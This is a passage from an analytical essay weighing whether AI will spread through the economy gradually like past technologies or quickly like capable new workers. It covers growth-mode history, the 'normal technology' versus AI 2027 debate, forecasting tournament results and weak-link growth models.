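Even that may be too strong, because the forecast relies on only two changes of economic mode, fewer than the three cases behind the gradual argument, and its result depends on the choice of formula. When Hanson added four exponential curves together, the next doubling time ranged from about three weeks to four years. He also tested this sum and his preferred formula using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the 20th century. The sum predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late.

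Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth might have accelerated continuously rather than through separate modes. A forecaster can use the history as evidence without trusting either model. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which past increases in growth are a reason to give some probability to another increase, even if nobody understands what caused them.

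The right historical comparison for AI depends on what it ends up doing. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. But he argues that AI could also be a "revolutionary technology". If it eventually replaced human labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

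Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly distinguish three degrees of practically irreversible change. AI would be "narrowly transformative" if it changed one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It would be "transformative" if it changed most important parts of life, as electricity did. It would be "radically transformative" if it also changed measures of human progress as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. They find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused a radical transformation. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps combined with other changes in society. They think AI might be such a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

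Even the great changes in economic growth were slow when measured in years. People farmed for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent. A gradualist can therefore accept both as precedents for AI and still expect its effects to take decades.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for judging how gradual AI's effects will be. Britain's Industrial Revolution lasted about 100 years, roughly a ninth of the time output took to double in the farming era. With a modern doubling time of 15 years, a transition of the same relative length would take less than two years. In Hanson's illustration of a future transition, the economy goes within six years from a barely noticeable acceleration to growing more than it had in the previous two million years. There is good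 reason to use calendar years as long as the new economy depends on people to learn, retire and pass laws, because people do these things at about the same pace as they did in 1800.

### A pattern or its causes?

The history of general-purpose technologies can support two claims about AI. The statistical claim is that such technologies take decades to have large effects, so AI probably will too. The causal claim is that they take decades when users face certain causes of delay, so AI will take decades if its users face enough of the same causes.

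The statistical and causal readings can give different forecasts for a particular use of AI. Suppose a hospital wants AI to write up doctors' notes and to prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. The statistical reading gives the same forecast for both, because both are uses of the same general-purpose technology. On the causal reading, note-writing may spread quickly because the hospital can buy the software and have doctors check the results. Prescribing may take much longer because it requires clinical trials, new laws and an agreement about who pays when a patient is harmed.

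The statistical claim applies only weakly to AI. It depends on a few cases, how economists chose them and the date from which a forecaster starts measuring. Including farming among the cases changes the kind of event being forecast. The claim still has some value for a forecaster who knows nothing else about AI, but a good deal of other information is available.

The causal claim applies better to AI, because one can check each cause separately. Two of the three causes of delay that Crafts identified look much weaker for AI. Its abilities have improved quickly, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than computer prices did. The third cause, the time firms need to reorganise, clearly remains and could cause a long delay by itself, since cheaper AI doesn't help a firm that can't decide how to use it.

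Narayanan and Kapoor also put more weight on causes than on the historical pattern. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, rather than any specific prediction. Many objections about small samples therefore don't apply to their argument. But to conclude that AI's effects will take decades, they also need to estimate how long each obstacle to AI's adoption will last, and their estimates rely on how long the equivalent steps took for electricity, computing and the internet. Those times would be a poor guide if AI could do some of the reorganising itself.

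### What would count against the gradualists?

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's effects will be gradual does not assume that AI will stop improving, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. When some readers became more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was a mistake. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to disprove because the most plentiful kind of evidence about AI, the performance of new models, has little bearing on it. They acknowledge that many readers find the thesis almost tautological.

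Rapid economic change soon after an advance in AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside barriers slow AI's effects. To make such cases easier to recognise, they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about barriers much more severely. If agents became able to do most bookkeeping, for example, and bookkeeping firms reorganised around them within two years, the barriers in that field would have proved weak.

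They also concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly develop better AI systems. If it led to unlimited acceleration in AI methods, they think some effects might arrive suddenly, even if AI still spread slowly through most of the economy. Because their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on such different ideas of how technology affects society, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale."

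Their clearest testable prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A machine gains a decisive advantage in chess by examining huge numbers of moves, but they argued that forecasting is different because some events are impossible to foresee with the available information. They think good human teams already come close to the best accuracy anyone could achieve.

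Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made people as accurate as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that AI is one of those tools. This is true, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because a human team that may use the best AI forecasts can always do at least as well as AI by copying them.

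In a more direct test, the forecasting platform Metaculus had ten professional forecasters compete as a team against a team of leading AI bots. Metaculus combined each team's individual forecasts into one, for example by taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

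| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead almost disappeared in a year. In the summer of 2026, it was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

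These tournaments cover much more than geopolitics; the spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI, has included questions about who would win elections in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the top two places in the spring of 2026, and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the Cup for the first time in September. The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large influence on who comes first.

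Results on another test, ForecastBench, also suggest that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing AI with a two-year-old human result is not a live contest. The Metaculus team tournaments avoid this problem and also show AI and humans to be about equal.

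Some forecasters have changed their minds about language models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his new view fits the tournament results.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still held at the end of 2026, but barely, because AI had caught up with a professional team without meaningfully outperforming it. If human teams are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, AI should stay about level with them; otherwise, it should pull ahead over the next few tournaments. The results so far fit both possibilities, because AI would have to catch up first in either case.

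A clear win for AI would refute what the gradualists say about the limits of forecasting. It would tell us less about how fast AI spreads, though forecasting could eventually provide evidence on that too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI removes much of this difficulty. If governments and companies can get good forecasts on demand but still make decisions as before, the gradualists will have a strong new example of an outside limit on AI's spread. If governments and companies quickly start to rely on the forecasts, the gradualists will have to explain why the usual barriers did not hold them back.

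## Would a general problem-solver spread like a technology or like a worker?

Mill owners and engineers had to work out how to use steam engines in cotton mills, and the time this took was part of the delay before productivity rose. A generally intelligent AI system could do some of this work itself. It might then spread through the economy less like a new engine than like new workers, who usually become useful within weeks of starting a job.

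### Who does the adapting?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in his 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* that major technologies take a long time to spread. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and two centuries later farmers were still ploughing with horses. Newcomen's engine produced only back-and-forth motion, so the best way to run a factory with one was to have it pump water for a water wheel. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Railways increased the number of horses at first, because horses were needed to carry goods between the station and the farm. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades too.

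Several readers replied that in all these cases people had to improve the technology and fit it into the economy. One suggested measuring this work in hours of skilled engineering. If AI can do the engineering itself, the work will take fewer years. If AI companies also use AI to improve AI, it will get better at the engineering as the work goes on.

The writer Gwern Branwen, also replying to Crawford, thought how fast AI spreads would depend on whether it assists workers or replaces them. Artists may take decades to learn everything a drawing program can do, but a customer can replace an artist with an image generator in minutes. Branwen had been asking artists about decorative capital letters for his website, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist that night.

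Branwen could switch so quickly because he could judge the letters at a glance, an ugly one would harm nobody, and he didn't have to change anything else about his website. Few jobs are that easy to hand over, but his example shows that replacing a worker can sometimes avoid the slow process of learning to use a new tool.

### Byrnes's immigrants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025). He asks how these immigrants enter the economy immediately if new technologies take a long time to do so, and argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

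When a software developer moves from Lagos to Toronto, she finds a job or starts a business, asks questions, and learns what she doesn't know. Companies there don't have to rebuild their offices or wait for someone to invent a use for her.

The comparison applies only to AI that can do what she does. By AGI, Byrnes means a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, doing research or learning a new skill. He stressed that no such system existed in 2025.

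A reader of Crawford's essay had already described this as a choice between reference classes. A forecaster who compares AI to new technologies would expect it to take decades to enter the economy, while one who compares it to educated and enterprising immigrants would expect years, months or even weeks. The choice depends on what the AI can do, so a forecaster may need to change reference class as AI improves.

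Byrnes thinks economists miss this because they treat AI as capital, like a machine. His earlier post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* starts from two of their own principles. When the number of workers grows, people eventually find productive work for them, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a product grows, manufacturers eventually learn to make it more cheaply. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so its work would stay valuable while its cost kept falling. Byrnes concludes that companies would have reason to keep making more of it, and that growth could become explosive.

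Two economists supported him in the comments. One, a professor, agreed that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Most of the objections came from readers who didn't give their profession. One said that the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is plausible within about a decade, which most academics doubt. On that view, an economist who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon could accept the comparison with immigrants and still expect AI's effects to be slow for now.

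### Does slow uptake mean that the ability is missing?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses Byrnes's comparison to judge existing models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he thinks firms make little use of AI outside coding because the models aren't good enough. He calls the common explanation, that technology takes time to diffuse, "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

If AI models were as capable as human workers, he argues, firms would find them easier to take on than people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and learn what its other AI workers already knew. Firms hire people all the time even though they can't easily tell a good candidate from a bad one. With AI, they could reduce that risk by running another copy of a model that had already done well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so firms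 should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could do the same work.

Patel said that knowledge workers' earnings were about 10,000 times AI companies' revenue, which seems exaggerated. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* puts the 2025 revenue of Anthropic alone at $9–10 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is still about 3,000 times Anthropic's revenue.

Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a microscope slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel agrees, but points out that her job contains many such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day. Training a model for each would cost more than it was worth, whereas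 a person can learn them from a few words of explanation.

Patel sees further evidence in what AI companies buy. They pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things at work. The spending could still make sense if it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel agrees for common tools, but thinks most jobs also require skills specific to one company.

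His inference from slow uptake has the following form:

1. If models were as capable as workers, firms would adopt them quickly.
2. Firms have not adopted them quickly.
3. So models are not as capable as workers.

The argument is valid, but gradualists reject its first premise. If law and habit would slow the adoption of even a very capable system, low revenue is weak evidence of what the system can do. When Patel raised the point in a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Amodei answered that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, and that AI companies still had to do a lot of selling.

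AI companies help separate the two explanations because they face few barriers to using their own models. They know how to use them, face little regulation of internal use, and would save a great deal on salaries if models could replace their staff. They still employ many people, which suggests that the models lack the necessary ability. The models' failure in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks suggests the same. Patel is therefore probably right that models are not yet equivalent to workers. But hospitals face barriers that AI companies don't, so he could still be wrong about how quickly hospitals would adopt a better system.

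Patel expected in 2025 that AGI would arrive within a decade or two, and that AI might take another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do. He expects this ability to develop gradually, with one company making some progress and competitors soon copying and improving on it. This weakens the comparison with immigrants, who arrive with their general abilities already developed. Firms would instead be taking on a worker who is very good at some things and very bad at others, and whose abilities change every few months. They may have to keep changing how they divide the work until those abilities stabilize.

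Patel also points out that people differ much more than copies of one model do. In knowledge work, the best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the average worker may add less than one would expect from its test scores. By the same reasoning, a model that matched the best workers could have a sudden and very large effect.

### The fastest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their case for slow diffusion on software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. They reviewed about 50 uses of such software and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety concerns. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

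Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples come from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay for the software, connect it to its records and train its doctors, but doctors simply started using ChatGPT. The paper cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Alexander, a doctor, says that he and a growing number of his medical colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the model to check for problems.

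They think this happened because language models are general and resemble people in some ways. A lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal, without changing how her firm works. This is good evidence for part of the comparison with workers, since earlier medical software could not be fitted into a doctor's routine so easily.

But in these examples, the AI only gives advice. The doctor can ignore it, and she remains responsible for the patient. If a hospital wanted AI to prescribe without her, it would need approvals that she didn't need when she asked it for a second opinion. The surveys also count anyone who uses AI, however lightly.

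Aggressive adopters are also more likely to set the pace if they can take business from cautious ones. An accounting firm that used AI to halve its prices could win clients from its rivals, who would have to adopt it too or close. But a hospital that ignored medical regulations to adopt AI faster might lose its licence, so its rivals could safely wait.

The AI Futures Project's forecast relies mainly on AI companies, the government and the armed forces moving quickly, and doesn't require every industry to do so. AI companies would use AI to speed up their research until they had superintelligence, and could then use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Alexander and his colleagues note that 51 percent of government employees in one survey used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with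 four AI companies in 2025.

The figures show that officials are interested in AI, but not that they would let it override their procedures. The argument also depends less on the comparison with workers than it first seems to, because the AI in this forecast removes the barriers that would otherwise slow it down, whereas skilled immigrants work within an economy's existing laws. Anyone who doubts that AI will become so powerful has little reason to expect the barriers to be removed. Alexander and his colleagues accept that industry has more barriers, especially where firms would have to build robots or refit factories.

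### What a capable newcomer still needs

Immigrants enter institutions designed for people. An employer knows how to interview, pay, insure and dismiss a developer from Lagos. She can sign a contract, and a court can hold her responsible if she steals from a client. An AI worker could read the company's files faster than she could, but many of these arrangements would not suit it.

Even for people, competence isn't always enough. A surgeon who moves abroad usually has to satisfy the local medical regulator before she can operate. One reader of Crawford's essay doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within months. Someone who moves from a senior job in one country to a senior job at a bank in another is a rare exception. Another reader answered that most immigrants have to find work quickly in order to eat. Both can be right, because immigrants can start work quickly in jobs that don't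 make full use of their skills, as when an engineer drives a taxi and the economy gets little benefit from her training.

How much a company has to reorganise also depends on how many workers it adds. A company that adds one developer to a team of ten can keep its routines, but one that adds 1,000 copies of an AI developer has to change how it assigns, checks and combines their work. Much of the reorganising that the comparison with a worker seemed to avoid is then still necessary. The copies might help plan the new routines, but managers would still have to agree to them.

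If an AI system prescribes the wrong drug, it has no savings to pay damages with and no career to lose, so the law has to assign liability to the hospital, the developer or someone else. A more accurate system would be cheaper to insure because it would make fewer mistakes, but the law would still have to decide who should pay for the remaining ones.

People need evidence before they trust a system or a worker, and they could sometimes gather it much faster for an AI system. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital needs to see about 30,000 cases without one. At 100 cases a day, that takes 300 days. If 100 hospitals test identical copies and pool their results, it takes three days. They could not do the same for 100 doctors, because each doctor makes different mistakes. But testing whether a treatment prevents heart attacks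 over five years still takes five years, however many hospitals take part.

Unlike an immigrant, each additional AI worker also needs chips and electricity to run. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the model, as computing power expands, firms automate every task that growth depends on, and output then grows at about the same rate as computing power. Even a perfect AI worker would therefore spread only as fast as companies could build data centres and power supplies, or find ways to run it on less hardware.

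Byrnes discussed this limit with a reader who thought that chips and electricity might become scarce, and that the slowest-growing input would set the pace. He replied that AGI has no fundamental need for rare materials, since human brains compute using sugar, water and oxygen, and that solar panels could supply the electricity without waiting for the grid. This is a reasonable argument that the limit isn't permanent, but we can't tell from it how many years it would take to design and build the alternatives.

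Voters may not welcome AI workers either. Another reader of Crawford's essay said that much of the world is now hostile to immigration, and imagined the same hostility leading to a worldwide ban on AI, though the reader didn't expect one. But if AI resembled a large group of new workers, people whose jobs were at risk would have a reason to demand limits on it.

### An illustration of faster adaptation

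The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an economy needs 30 years to adapt to a new technology, in steps that have to happen one after another. AI can do a share *s* of the work ten times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before. The total time in years is

30(1 − s) + 3s

The table also shows what happens if AI is 100 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Years if AI is 10 times as fast | Years if AI is 100 times as fast |
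|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 16.5 | 15.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.3 |

If AI can speed up only half of the work, making that half 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves little more than a year. Raising the share AI can speed up from 50 to 90 percent saves almost 11 years. The forecast therefore depends much more on what AI can't speed up than on how fast it does everything else. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

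Suppose the 30 years consist of 18 years of redesigning workplaces and writing software, 5 years of retraining staff, and 7 years of changing the law. If AI makes only the redesign and software work ten times faster, the total falls to 13.8 years. If it speeds up retraining by the same factor, the total falls to 9.3 years. Changing the law then takes up about three-quarters of the total, so a law that was a minor cause of delay for an older technology could be the main cause of delay for AI.

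Real economies make many adjustments at the same time, and the causes of delay overlapped during electrification. If redesign takes 30 years and legal change takes 20 over the same period, the whole process takes 30 years. If AI cuts redesign to 3 years, the process still takes 20 because of the legal change, so AI saves only 10 years despite removing 27 years of redesign work.

The share that AI can speed up may also change. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show that safety limits how quickly AI can learn from the real world. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that AI took two decades largely because it needs far more experience than a person to learn the same thing. If later systems need much less experience, that delay could shrink. The public might still want many miles of evidence before trusting a new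 AI driver that companies could copy into a million cars.

Byrnes and Alexander's group in effect expect AI, once it is capable enough, to do close to 100 percent of the work of adapting to it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect important parts of that work to remain slow. Nobody has measured the share AI could do, and it would differ between industries. A translation agency could probably hand over nearly all the work, and a nuclear power station far less.

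### What both sides accept

*Common Ground*, a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, describes more agreement between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" than either side had expected. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, faster and cheaper. Before then, according to the statement, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to others. Research will speed up, but not dramatically, because when AI automates one part of the process, another part will limit the pace. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the software and routines it needs.

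They also agree that if strong AGI were built and deployed within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Part of the reason, as Byrnes argues, is that strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks as machines took over old ones.

This is a smaller concession by Narayanan and Kapoor than it may appear, because the condition includes deployment, and they can still think that people would be slow to deploy such a system. They say that if strong AGI were in use within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. If strong AGI developed more gradually, they think their approach could remain helpful along the way, though they don't claim to foresee what would follow. The *AI 2027* team also qualifies the agreement, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at most jobs long before it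 matches them at all jobs.

*Common Ground* leaves four main disputes:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could developers build strong AGI? | Current progress is leading towards it | Only through a long process of feedback from the real world |
| How far are test scores from usefulness at work? | There is an important gap, but some tests are good evidence of progress in automating AI research | The gap is large, and top scores don't mean that a job is easy to automate |
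| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
| When will AI outperform people at nearly everything? | Three of the authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI | People will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |

The two sides therefore agree that ordinary AI spreads like a technology. They disagree mainly about whether, and how soon, AI will become enough like a worker to spread like one. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, as machines now do most physical work. They think people would still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI and deciding how to use it.

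### Weak links

Output could grow slowly even if AI joined firms as easily as a new employee. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this with "weak links", the tasks that limit what everything else can produce. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can solve a huge set of equations in an instant, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

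Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives two examples from the article. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output only to a limited extent. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones puts at half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19 percent.

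A simple formula gives the same result. If a share *x* of inputs becomes unlimited and the others stay as they are, output multiplies by

(1 − x)<sup>−σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Here σ measures how easily one input can substitute for another. Values below 1 mean that plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. With σ = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Share of inputs that becomes unlimited | Increase in output |
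|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 216% |
| 100% | No limit |

Most of the gain comes when the last few inputs stop being scarce. The formula holds the other inputs fixed, so it understates the gain if office workers replaced by AI do other useful work.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models how this could develop over time. Automation helps researchers produce ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. If AI continues the pattern of earlier automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but even in this extreme case, weak links hold back growth for decades in the model.

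To estimate the pace of past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks firms had automated each year. They got this information from ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their forecast is therefore more useful for showing how strongly a few remaining tasks can limit growth than for providing reliable dates.

In July 2026 Peter McCluskey objected on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that the disagreement is really about how general AI will be. He expects the economy to be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Their model assumes that the set of tasks AI can't do will keep shrinking slowly, as it has in the past. McCluskey thinks AI broke from that pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017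 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

Jones's examples of tasks that may take decades to automate include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He still expects weak links after that, but mostly in things like energy rather than human labour. He believes the model would produce roughly the growth he expects if it used his assumptions. If so, the model can't be used to determine how general AI will be, because its users have to assume an answer before they can forecast growth.

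McCluskey's dates depend on robots being able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade. He thinks the software can already learn well enough and mainly needs more computing power and data, so the obstacle is ordinary hardware engineering. Patel thinks the obstacle is software. People can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely after very little training, which suggests that the machines are already good enough for many tasks. They lack software that learns as people do, so AI companies have to collect examples from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

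Patel's evidence is stronger on what robots can do, because the same machine becomes useful when a person controls it. The price and reliability of the hardware could still determine how many firms buy robots. A hotel has no use for a robot that folds laundry perfectly if it costs more than the staff or breaks down every week.
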